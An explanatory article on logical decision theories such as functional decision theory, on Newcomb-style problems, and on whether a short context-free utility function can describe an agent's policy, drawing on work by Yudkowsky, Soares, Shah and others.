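# Logical decision theory and whether an agent's policy can be summed up by a compact utility function

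## Background: utility functions, policies and Newcomb's problem

Logical decision theory is a family of theories of rational choice in which an agent evaluates a choice as the output of its decision algorithm. The agent therefore considers the consequences of that output wherever the algorithm runs and wherever somebody has predicted it. The best-known member is functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to the two standard accounts. A utility function, a much older device, assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers options with a higher probability-weighted average. People often treat it as a short summary of what an agent would do in any situation.

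Some writers argue that logical decision theory is incompatible with the idea that a compact utility function can sum up an agent's policy. Their arguments differ, and most appeared piecemeal in papers and forum exchanges, but they all draw on a few ideas from ordinary decision theory and on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

### Outcomes, lotteries and policies

An outcome is a way things can turn out for the agent. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A policy is a rule that specifies which action an agent takes after each possible observation.

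The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a stroll, which can illustrate all of these terms with a few invented numbers. The stroll has three possible outcomes: very comfortable (dry, no umbrella), comfortable (with an umbrella, whatever the weather) and miserable (wet, no umbrella). We can assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of the middle outcome then depends on which lottery between the best and worst outcomes the walker thinks is exactly as good as a comfortable stroll. If that lottery has a 3/4 chance of the best outcome, the comfortable stroll has a utility of 3/4.

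The walker now has a barometer. When it is rising, the chance of a dry day is 0.9, so leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.9, against 0.75 for taking it. When it is falling, the chance of a dry day is 0.4, so taking the umbrella is better, with an expected utility of 0.75 against 0.4. Two observations and two actions allow four policies. If the barometer rises on half of all days, the average expected utility is 0.825 for taking the umbrella only when the barometer is falling, 0.75 for always taking it, 0.65 for never taking it, and 0.575 for taking it only when the barometer is rising. Picking the best action after each reading therefore produces the best policy overall, as one would expect when nobody is trying to predict the walker.

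The scale is arbitrary because multiplying every utility by a positive constant and adding another constant doesn't change any preference. For example, utilities of 1, 4 and 5 would describe the same walker as 0, 3/4 and 1.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

All this assumed that the walker ranks lotteries by expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences allow that description. Their theorem has four axioms:

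- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, must not reverse the preference between them.

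An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. The theorem derives this function from the agent's preferences. It does not require the agent to know the function or calculate with it, and it does not imply that the function is short.

Independence carries most of the weight. Suppose you prefer B to A, and someone offers you a coin flip: on heads you get the one you picked, on tails you get C regardless. Your pick makes no difference on tails, so (the thought goes) only the heads branch should count, and there you prefer B. Philosophers dispute whether rationality demands this, and plenty of people violate it. The economist Maurice Allais devised the standard case in the 1950s. The encyclopedia's version uses a hundred numbered tickets, one of which someone draws at random:

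| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is a sure thing, and also prefer L3 to L4, because both could pay nothing and L3 has the bigger prize. No utility function u over dollar amounts fits both preferences. With u($0) set to zero, preferring L2 to L1 means that u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.66 × u($2,400), which simplifies to 0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500). Preferring L3 to L4 means the opposite, that 0.33 × u($2,500) > 0.34 × u($2,400). The two pairs of lotteries differ only in the last column, where both lotteries in a pair pay the same amount. Under independence, that column cannot affect which lottery you prefer.

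The theorem applies to options whose outcome probabilities are given, but real actions don't come with such probabilities. To compute an action's expected utility, one must first decide how probable each outcome is on the supposition that the agent performs the action. Decision theorists have disagreed for more than fifty years about how to assign these probabilities.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied the agent, put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing, and then left. The predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent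 makes.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory ranks an act by the utility an agent should expect on learning that it has performed the act. Causal decision theory ranks an act by the utility that would result from performing it, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses both rules as formulas. An evidential agent picks the act a that maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among cases where the act is a. A causal agent picks the act a that maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention set the act to a and left everything causally upstream of it unchanged.

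Take utility to be proportional to money. On the evidential calculation, one-boxing makes it probable to degree p that the million is there, and two-boxing makes it probable to degree 1 − p:

- One-boxing: p × 1,000,000.
- Two-boxing: (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p.

One-boxing has the higher conditional expectation when 1,000,000p > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, which simplifies to p > 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. At p = 0.99, the accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the conditional expectation is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

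The causal calculation does not depend on p. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is already in the box. Nothing the agent does now can change q, so one-boxing is worth q × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q. It dominates one-boxing, meaning that it is better in each column of the table.

The threshold depends on p being the right probability for this particular agent, given everything else she knows, as Neal (2026) stresses in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. In one story he discusses, a 99% accurate predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that philosophy students nearly always two-box. She can therefore infer that the opaque box is empty before she decides anything, and she can no longer use 99% as the probability that the box is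 full if she one-boxes. Neal also disagrees with Nozick about how accurate the predictor must be for the choice to be puzzling. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal expects that many people would still take one, and the conditional expectations at that accuracy favour one-boxing ($600,000 against $401,000).

One-boxers point out that people who choose as they do end up rich. Two-boxers have a decent reply, which the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates with air travel. Business-class passengers are richer than other passengers, but buying a business-class ticket won't make you rich. On this view, the one-boxer was lucky enough to be offered a choice between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, and took the smaller sum. The textbook also gives the example of a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants you to do well. Whatever she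 sees, she will signal "take both", so you know her advice without needing the signal.

Evidential decision theory also has trouble with other problems. Suppose smoking is pleasant and harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. The same textbook assigns utilities of 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for both and −10 for cancer without smoking. The agent's chance of cancer is 80% if she smokes and 20% if she doesn't. The evidential expectation is therefore −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so an evidential agent abstains, even though smoking makes her better off by 1 whether or not she has the gene. Most people find abstaining here worse than one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

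The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that causal decision theorists can concede that a person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, since the disposition causes the predictor to fill the box. They can still maintain that the act of one-boxing is irrational when the moment comes. On this view, the best policy is to one-box but the best act is to take both boxes, whereas the walker with the barometer faced no such conflict between policy and act.

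### The logical decision theories

Logical decision theorists reject that gap. They developed their proposal mostly outside philosophy journals, on internet forums and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute).

Timeless decision theory came first. Yudkowsky discussed the idea before writing it up in full in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). An agent that follows it decides as if it were determining the output of the abstract computation it implements. Updateless decision theory grew out of Wei Dai's 2009 forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An agent that follows this theory chooses by the prior over all possible observations, without discarding the possibilities that an observation rules out. Functional decision theory followed in 2017 and has replaced timeless decision theory. Its agents ask which output of their decision function would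 be best.

In between, Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, singled out two recent insights as promising: selecting whole policies, and reasoning about what would follow if an algorithm had a different output. "Logical decision theory" is the name for this family of theories. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft written from the advocates' side, acknowledges that none of them is clearly better than the others in every respect. The version of functional decision theory it describes chooses a policy rather than a single action, so it is also updateless.

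### Compact and context-free

A utility function is attractive as a summary of an agent partly because it can be compact, meaning much shorter to write down than the policy it describes. Suppose the walker had twenty instruments, each reading high or low. A written-out policy would need an entry for each of the 2²⁰ possible observations, a little over a million. The walker would still have the same three utilities, and we could compute every entry from them, together with the walker's probabilities and the instruction to maximise expected utility.

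A utility function u is context-free if its only input is the outcome, so that an outcome has the same value whatever the situation, the other options, or what the agent would do elsewhere. Parts of this requirement appear in earlier work. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, requires as an axiom that learning the state of the world does not change how an agent ranks outcomes. John Broome has argued that the desirability of a fully specified option should not vary with the available alternatives. He holds that if the context changes how the agent sees the option, the option's description should include that change.

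Broome's repair is always available. Someone with Allais's preferences can distinguish "$0" from "$0 after turning down a certain $2,400" and give the second a lower utility. This makes the function context-free again but adds an outcome to its list. Repeating this for every observation an agent might make can make the list as long as the policy. A utility function that need not be compact can be made to fit almost anything, so the interesting claim is that a single function is both compact and context-free.

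Logical decision theory complicates the last part of the definition, what the agent would do elsewhere. Suppose two rooms have the same two boxes and the same four possible payouts. In the first room, a fair coin decided whether the million went in. Two-boxing is worth $501,000 on average and one-boxing $500,000, so a functional decision theorist takes both boxes. In the second room, a 99% accurate predictor decided by modelling her decision procedure, and she leaves the $1,000 behind. She acts differently there because her algorithm has, in effect, already produced its answer once inside the predictor.

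In these two rooms, her utilities are the same and only her probabilities differ. But the probabilities differ because of what her algorithm outputs in other situations, including, for an updateless agent, ones she already knows she is not in. If an agent's action depends on what its algorithm outputs in other situations, can one short, context-free utility function still describe its policy?

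## How a decision is treated as the output of an algorithm

Whether a short utility function can describe an agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) depends on what the agent computes when it decides and where utilities enter that computation. Yudkowsky and Soares start from causal decision theory, in which an agent considers an alternative by imagining its body acting differently. In FDT, the agent instead imagines its decision function returning a different answer. The decision function is the fixed procedure that turns the agent's beliefs, goals and observations into an action, and other people or machines may also be running or modelling it.

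### Subjunctive dependence

Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe each add 6288 and 1048, and both show 7336. Neither display causes the other, but anyone who reads one can be fairly sure what the other shows, even if the machines have different designs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. The two machines compute the same function, so both displays depend on its value. The machines don't need a shared history, since humans and aliens could discover arithmetic separately and build calculators that agree.

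Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the display and, through it, on the sum. Correlation alone isn't subjunctive dependence. For example, the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo might both happen to be pink. If someone had bought a green one in Paris instead, the Tokyo calculator would still have been pink.

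The predictor in Newcomb's problem resembles the second calculator. She has some representation of the agent, perhaps a mental model or a computer simulation, and bases her prediction on what it does. The gene in the smoking problem does not compute the agent's decision, so a functional agent takes one box in the first problem and smokes in the second. Neal, who prefers causal decision theory, reads FDT the same way and argues that a functional agent should smoke even if the gene affects people's decision rules rather than their desires. Other people may share the agent's rule, but their smoking does not affect her health.

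A prediction can be accurate without depending on the agent's decision function. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed agent who follows functional decision theory and knows this takes both boxes, because the prediction didn't depend on her reasoning.

### The formula

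To apply this idea, the agent needs a model of the world that includes mathematical facts as well as physical ones. One variable might stand for the value of 6288 + 1048, with nearly all its probability on 7336. Another stands for the output of the agent's own decision function on its present input. The agent sets that variable to one possible action, recalculates everything that depends on it, leaves everything else alone and works out the expected utility. It does this for every action and then performs the one that scored highest. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, slightly adapted:

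FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E( V | do( "FDT(P, G, x)" = a ) )

- x is what the agent has observed.
- P is a probability distribution representing the agent's beliefs, including its beliefs about what various functions output.
- G is a graph whose arrows record which variables depend on which others, whether for causal, logical or mathematical reasons.
- a is one of a finite set of actions, and argmaxₐ picks the action that makes the expression after it largest.
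- V is the utility of the outcome, and E is the probability-weighted average.
- do is an operation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causal models. It sets a variable by hand, recalculates the variables downstream of it and leaves the rest as they were.

A causal agent instead maximises E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x ), where ACT is its physical act and OBS its observation. It intervenes on the act rather than on the function's output, and it conditions on x, which discards every possibility that x rules out. In the functional formula, x appears only in the variable's name, so a new observation changes which output the agent sets but doesn't remove any possibilities.

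The function appears inside its own definition because the agent has to identify which function in its model it is running. The quotation marks (underlining in the original) show that the inner expression is the name of a variable, not its value. The agent can use the name before it knows the value, much as a student can write "the answer to question 5" before working it out. A model can contain a variable whose name includes a description of that model. The logician Stephen Kleene showed how in 1938 with a theorem for constructing programs that contain accurate representations of themselves.

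A natural objection is that an agent able to follow this reasoning can foresee that it will take one box, so it is 99% sure that the million is there and should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agent chooses by comparing imagined cases, and that in the case where its function returns "two-box" the probability of a full box is only 0.01, however sure the agent is that the box in front of it is full. They liken these imagined cases to notes on scratch paper, which the agent makes from its beliefs but does not believe. Their reply assumes that it makes sense to suppose a fixed function returns something it doesn't, which is a separate difficulty.

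The answer also depends on the arrows in G, and nobody has a general method for drawing them. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say the lack of a similar method for other kinds of subjunctive dependence is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Arbital expresses doubt that such graphs can represent anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places.

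Levinstein and Soares encounter this problem in a case from the philosopher Andy Egan, in which pressing a button kills all psychopaths. The agent would like a world without psychopaths but is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. If being a psychopath just means being disposed to do such things, the graph has an arrow from the agent's function to whether she is a psychopath, and she does not press the button. Levinstein and Soares find this reading the most natural, but they acknowledge that one could draw the graph so that psychopathy bypasses her reasoning and partly controls her actions.

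### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

An agent and her exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They can't communicate, but they know that they reason identically. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent these payoffs, with utility equal to dollars, and the twin's payoffs mirror them:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
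| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

A causal agent therefore reasons as she does in Newcomb's problem. Her act doesn't affect her twin's, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each leaves with $1,000.

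The functional agent's model has one variable for the shared function's output, with arrows to both players' acts. If she sets it to "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. She compares only these two outcomes, not the ones in which the twins act differently, so she cooperates.

The calculation extends to an imperfect copy. Suppose the other player's output would match the agent's with probability r, whichever action she chose. The calculation is then the same as the evidential one in Newcomb's problem, with r in place of the predictor's accuracy, so she cooperates if r is above 0.5005. To estimate r, however, she would need to know how the output of an algorithm that is only similar to hers varies with the output of her own. Levinstein and Soares concede that no full theory of such similarity exists.

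The other player doesn't have to resemble the agent. Arbital describes FairBot, a short program that runs its opponent's code to see what the opponent would do against FairBot, and cooperates if the opponent would cooperate. Suppose defecting against a cooperator pays $3, mutual cooperation $2 and mutual defection $1. A functional agent who knows FairBot's code cooperates and gets $2, since defecting would get her $1. Against a program that always cooperates, she defects and gets $3. The payoff table and her utilities are the same in both games, but her action differs because only FairBot's move depends on her function's output.

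An evidential agent would also cooperate with her twin, because cooperating is good evidence that the twin will too. The two theories differ in a case from Soares and Fallenstein. An honest, infallible predictor knows whether the agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these is true: the house is sound and she will pay on reading the letter, or it has termites and she won't. An evidential agent who receives the letter reasons that paying would show the house is sound, so she pays.

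The functional agent considers what her function returns when it receives such a letter. Let t be the probability of termites, which doesn't depend on anything she decides. If the function returns "pay", the letter comes only when the house is sound, and her expected loss is 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t). If it returns "refuse", her expected loss is 1,000,000t. She refuses. (Levinstein and Soares reach the same verdict with a slightly different sum, which charges the payer $1,000 even when there are termites and no letter would come.)

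### Death in Damascus

The title of Levinstein and Soares's paper refers to a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned into a decision problem. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has perfectly predicted where she will be and has already decided to go there. She can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she values survival at $1,000.

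A causal agent who expects to stay concludes that she would live if she fled, but once she expects to flee, she concludes that she would live if she stayed. On a version of causal decision theory that the philosopher James Joyce defends, she deliberates until the two options look equally good, which happens when her probability of staying is 0.5005. Either choice is then permissible. She dies whichever she chooses, and fleeing also costs her a dollar. A functional agent treats Death's location as depending on her function's output, so she expects to die in either city and stays to save the dollar.

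Levinstein and Soares then make the trip to Aleppo free and add a third option, climbing Mount Olympus for $1,001. A traveller who dies there gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501, for a net gain of $500, while one who survives has a net loss of $1.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
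| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Olympus is worse than either city in every column of the payoff table, so a causal agent never climbs it and dies in one of the cities with a payoff of 0. A functional agent compares only the cells where Death is waiting for her, which are worth 0 in each city and 500 on Olympus, so she climbs. Both agents assign the same utilities to all nine cells, but they act differently because only the causal agent counts escaping Death as a possible result of her choice.

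Levinstein and Soares regard this as a decisive case against causal decision theory. Sjölander complains that they declare evidential decision theory right and causal decision theory wrong about such problems without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. The complaint has some merit, since the argument relies on readers agreeing that climbing is the right choice. Yudkowsky and Soares do propose judging performance by the utility agents achieve in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, but they admit that they can't yet define fairness formally.

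### One output or a whole policy

The formula sets the function's output for one input, the agent's actual observation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy and then looks up the action that policy gives for its actual observation. They leave this version out of their main presentation because, as far as they can tell, it matters only in problems with several agents.

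Choosing a whole policy instead of a single output can change the result. In an invented example, an agent and her copy each receive a card, one red and one blue, and each leaves by the left or the right door. They win a prize if they leave by different doors. Suppose the agent has the red card and sets only her output for red. On the simplest graph, her output for blue is a separate variable that her choice doesn't change. If she has no idea what it is, both doors look equally good. Her copy is in the same position, so if they break ties in the same way, they leave by the same door and win nothing. An agent who compares whole policies sees that "left on red, right on blue" guarantees the prize, as does the reverse. Her copy runs the same search and breaks ties in the same way, so they choose the same policy and leave by different doors.

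Arbital builds this into its formula for FDT:

Q(s) = [ argmax over π of Σᵢ U(oᵢ) × P(Q = π ▷ oᵢ) ](s)

Here Q is the agent's algorithm, s is its sense data, π is a policy and each oᵢ is a possible outcome with utility U(oᵢ). P(Q = π ▷ oᵢ) is the probability of that outcome supposing that, as a matter of logic, Q returns π. The s stands outside the brackets because the agent is updateless, meaning that it finds the best policy before applying that policy to what it has seen.

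Such an agent optimises its policy as a whole. Each act is one entry in that policy, and the best policy may contain acts that look poor on their own.

### Choosing a rule under logical causation

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) redescribes FDT as a modified causal decision theory. Its graphs pair each ordinary variable with a second variable for the mechanism that determines it. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule, R. In Newcomb's problem, R influences both what the agent does and how the predictor makes her prediction. An FDT agent picks the rule r that maximises E(U | do(R = r)), without conditioning on any observation. The effects of this intervention have to follow logical dependence rather than ordinary physical causation.

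The twin problem shows why this last requirement matters. Both twins have the same source code, which compiles into the same rule for each of them. In a physical model, changing the agent's rule means changing the result of compiling the code in her own case, which leaves her twin alone. In a logical model, it means changing how the code compiles everywhere, so the twin's rule changes too. MacDermott and colleagues work out what six theories imply:

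| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateless causal | One-box | Defect |
| Evidential | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One-box | Cooperate |
| FDT, but conditioning on observations | One-box | Cooperate |
| FDT | One-box | Cooperate |

A causal agent who chooses a whole rule will take one box, but to cooperate with her twin she also needs the logical notion of causation. The last two rows match here, but they differ once the agent can see into the box.

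MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the redescription simplifies slightly, because the formula Yudkowsky and Soares published selects an output for the current observation rather than a whole rule. The redescription also makes the problem of the missing arrows more precise. An evidential agent can learn what she needs by watching similar agents, and a causal agent could in principle learn it from randomised experiments, but nobody can yet describe, even in principle, how a functional agent would discover what depends logically on her rule. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute, since it needs only correlations and seems to differ from FDT only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly posed.

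### Where the utility function enters

None of these accounts derives the agent's utilities from its behaviour. Levinstein and Soares "take for granted" that the agent already has a probability function and a utility function over outcomes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, V stands for U(outcome), where U is the utility function. U takes only an outcome as input, so it is context-free by construction. It need not be compact, because the formula allows any assignment of numbers to outcomes that keeps the expected utilities finite. Copies and predictors affect the agent's choice only through the probabilities.

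An agent's utilities help determine which function it is running. In their formal treatment of the smoking problem, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the gene (a lesion, in their version) works by changing what the agent wants. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her if she has the lesion and −$1 if she doesn't. They represent the two cases as two decision functions with separate variables in the graph, and the agent has to decide without knowing which function is hers. They agree with critics that this is contrived. Still, their formula implies that two functional agents with different goals are running different functions, even if their code is otherwise identical.

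An agent's behaviour may also differ from what its decision function returns. Levinstein and Soares discuss a case of Joyce's in which someone is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and not shooting 0. A fifth of the population have a lesion that makes them less nervous but makes their hands shake, so they are more likely to shoot and always miss. The lesion can't change what a mathematical function returns, so Levinstein and Soares suppose that, with probability y, an agent shoots or holds back automatically, whatever FDT would have her do, and that the lesion affects which of these she does.

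In the remaining cases, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so the function returns "shoot". Levinstein and Soares grant that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. They also grant that filling in the story differently can change the problem and its answer. In their version, a utility function combined with FDT would describe only the part of the agent's behaviour that the function controls.

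### Joyce's representation theorem

Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to a theorem in Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) that derives utilities from preferences. It concerns an agent who ranks options under various suppositions and judges how likely things are under those suppositions. If her rankings and judgments satisfy Joyce's axioms, she will want to maximise a sum of utilities, with each outcome's utility weighted by the probability of that outcome on the supposition that she performs the act.

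The theorem does not specify what it means to suppose an act. Evidential agents do this by conditioning on the act, and causal agents by intervening on it. Joyce concluded that the two camps value prospects in the same way and disagree only about the "epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate acts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT is another such perspective, which adds logical constraints to the causal ones, and that the theorem therefore applies to it.

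They argue this briefly, from the form of their formula, and don't prove a new theorem. If they are right, a functional agent who satisfies the axioms has a utility function whose expected value, calculated with FDT's suppositions, ranks her acts as she does. Neither one-boxing nor cooperating with a twin would then by itself rule out having a utility function.

The theorem would assume, rather than show, that functional agents satisfy the axioms. It also wouldn't supply the graph G or limit the length of U. A policy records only what the agent does after each observation, but the theorem would also require her rankings and likelihood judgments under suppositions. For a functional agent, these include suppositions that her function returns something it never returns, and no record of her behaviour could include such a case.

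## How a utility function can compress a policy, and when it does not

A utility function usefully summarizes a policy only if it is shorter than the policy. That depends on how we measure length and on what else the description may contain.

### Description length

The description length of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have a very short description because a one-line program prints them, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have no such description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁹ programs that are at least 20 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 500,000 can be compressed by 20 bits or more.

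The description length of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other. No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. The length of any program that produces x is an upper bound on K(x), but a shorter program may exist.

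Written out at one bit per entry (umbrella or no umbrella), the policy of the walker with twenty instruments takes up 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 bits. Most policies of this size have no description much shorter than that, but the walker's does. With utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1, maximising expected utility amounts to leaving the umbrella at home whenever the chance of a dry day is above 3/4. If the instruments' errors are independent of each other given the weather, Bayes' rule yields that chance from 41 numbers: how often days are dry, and how often each instrument reads high on dry days and on wet ones. At 32 bits each, these numbers take up 1,312 bits, and a short program can use them to regenerate all 1,048,576 entries, including those for readings the walker will never see.

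In general,

K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(P) + K(M) + c

where π is the policy, U the utility function, P the agent's world-model (its beliefs about what is likely and what leads to what), M the procedure that finds the best action, and c the small fixed cost of joining the parts. In the walker's case U contributes a single number and P contributes nearly everything else. If the instruments' errors followed no pattern, P could be longer than the policy.

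### The wrapper

So far the utility function has scored outcomes such as getting wet, but it can also score whole trajectories. In *Math for AI safety* (2026), for instance, the utility view of an agent consists of a utility function on trajectories and the question of which policy maximises its expectation. If a trajectory includes the agent's own actions, every policy maximises some utility function.

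The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives a simple construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any policy π, and let h be the history so far and a the next action:

U(h, a) = 1 if π would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

U gives an agent 1 at each step where it follows π and 0 at each step where it departs from π. This means π maximises U, whatever policy π is.

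Daniel Dewey had used a similar construction for observation-utility maximisers, which he proposed in *Learning What to Value* (2011) as an alternative to agents that maximise an external reward signal. These agents assign a utility to their whole history of actions and observations, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. In an earlier draft, Dewey remarked that they have no characteristic behaviour, because any agent can be described this way by assigning 1 to a history in which every action matches what the agent would have done, and 0 to all others. Dewey's function scores the history as a whole, so after one deviation every continuation is worth 0 and all actions score equally. Shah's function scores each step, so it still picks out the policy's next action after a deviation.

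Forum writers call this construction the wrapper, and its description length is easy to measure. A program for U can contain a program for π and add an instruction to compare its output with a, so K(U) ≤ K(π) + c. In the other direction, a program for π can try each available action and return the one that U scores as 1, so K(π) ≤ K(U) + c. K(U) and K(π) therefore differ by at most a constant. A world-model does not help, because the value of an action does not depend on its consequences.

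Any policy π can be turned into a utility maximiser by wrapping it in a program that assigns the highest utility to whatever action π would take. Having a utility function is therefore trivial, and the wrapper is a poor summary of the policy. To score an action, the program must first work out what π would do, and it could simply do that and behave the same way without any utilities. Defenders of the construction correctly reply that the scoring step makes the program a utility maximiser, which is all an existence proof needs. But the proof gives no reason to expect a utility function shorter than the policy.

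A utility function that assigns the same value to everything is very short, but every policy maximises it, so we can't use it to work out which policy an agent follows. To summarise a policy, a utility function must be short and, together with the world-model and the maximising procedure, single out that policy.

### A machine that goes in a circle

In the comments on ChrisHallquist's *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (2012), LessWrong users timtyler and Manfred argued about how compactly a utility function can describe an agent. Timtyler had quoted the claim that a utility function can express the actions of any computable agent, including humans. Manfred objected that most such functions are too big to store, because they assign a separate number to each course the universe might take and "don't get compressed much from there". Timtyler replied that a utility-based description is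 at most slightly longer than the shortest description available, because one can always put a wrapper around that description.

Manfred then described a machine with three memory states, which goes from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. Its choices are a function of its internal state, but he argued that they don't maximise any function of that state. Timtyler answered with a utility function that first checks where the machine is:

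| Machine is now at | U(A) | U(B) | U(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A machine that always moves to the state with the highest number in the current row goes round the circle. Manfred replied that a function of three states needs only three numbers, and that timtyler had instead written down "all the expected utilities". That is, the table lists how good each move is from each position, which one would normally calculate from a utility function.

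The table isn't context-free, since it assigns B a value of 1 when the machine is at A and 0 when it is at B or C. Broome would repair this by treating each move as a separate outcome, so that "B, coming from A" differs from "B, coming from C". The function is then context-free, but it has nine entries, while the policy has three. A shorter version would assign 1 to moving to the next letter and 0 to anything else, but this only restates the policy with scores added.

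Part of the disagreement was about what a utility function may take as input. Timtyler argued that an agent has access only to its internal state and its senses, so any utility function it computes over the world corresponds to one computed over those. Manfred wanted a function of the external world, at least for designing a good AI. He reconsidered Dewey's agents, which can assign 1 to everything and so refuse any offer to raise their utility, and conceded that his argument against wrappers was weaker. But he noted that Dewey's construction assumes an infinite memory tape, which the three-state machine lacks. On such a tape, the second visit to A leaves a different record from the first, so nothing ever repeats.

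### Limiting what the utilities may score

Shah used the wrapper against an argument about AI that starts from coherence arguments. These are meant to show that an agent whose choices don't fit expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Proponents reason that a very capable AI would avoid such strategies, so we should model it as an expected utility maximiser and therefore as something that pursues goals. Shah accepts that we can model it as a maximiser but denies that this tells us anything about goals, because we can model everything that way.

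He gives three examples of agents without goals in the ordinary sense: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a table filled in at random. All three maximise some utility function, and nobody can exploit them, but the robot's utility function is very short and the random table's is enormously long. A short utility function therefore isn't enough to make an agent goal-directed. The robot's is short only because its policy is, and it is no shorter than a description of the twitch.

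Shah expects an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time. Such a function has to be relatively simple for anyone to represent it, and simple functions seem especially likely to produce goals. This is a claim about how people build agents, and it doesn't follow from coherence arguments. He also notes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem becomes more interesting when outcomes are snapshots of the world at a moment rather than entire histories. But snapshots leave out some of what we care about. Two worlds might look identical tonight even though someone kept a promise in one and broke it in the other.

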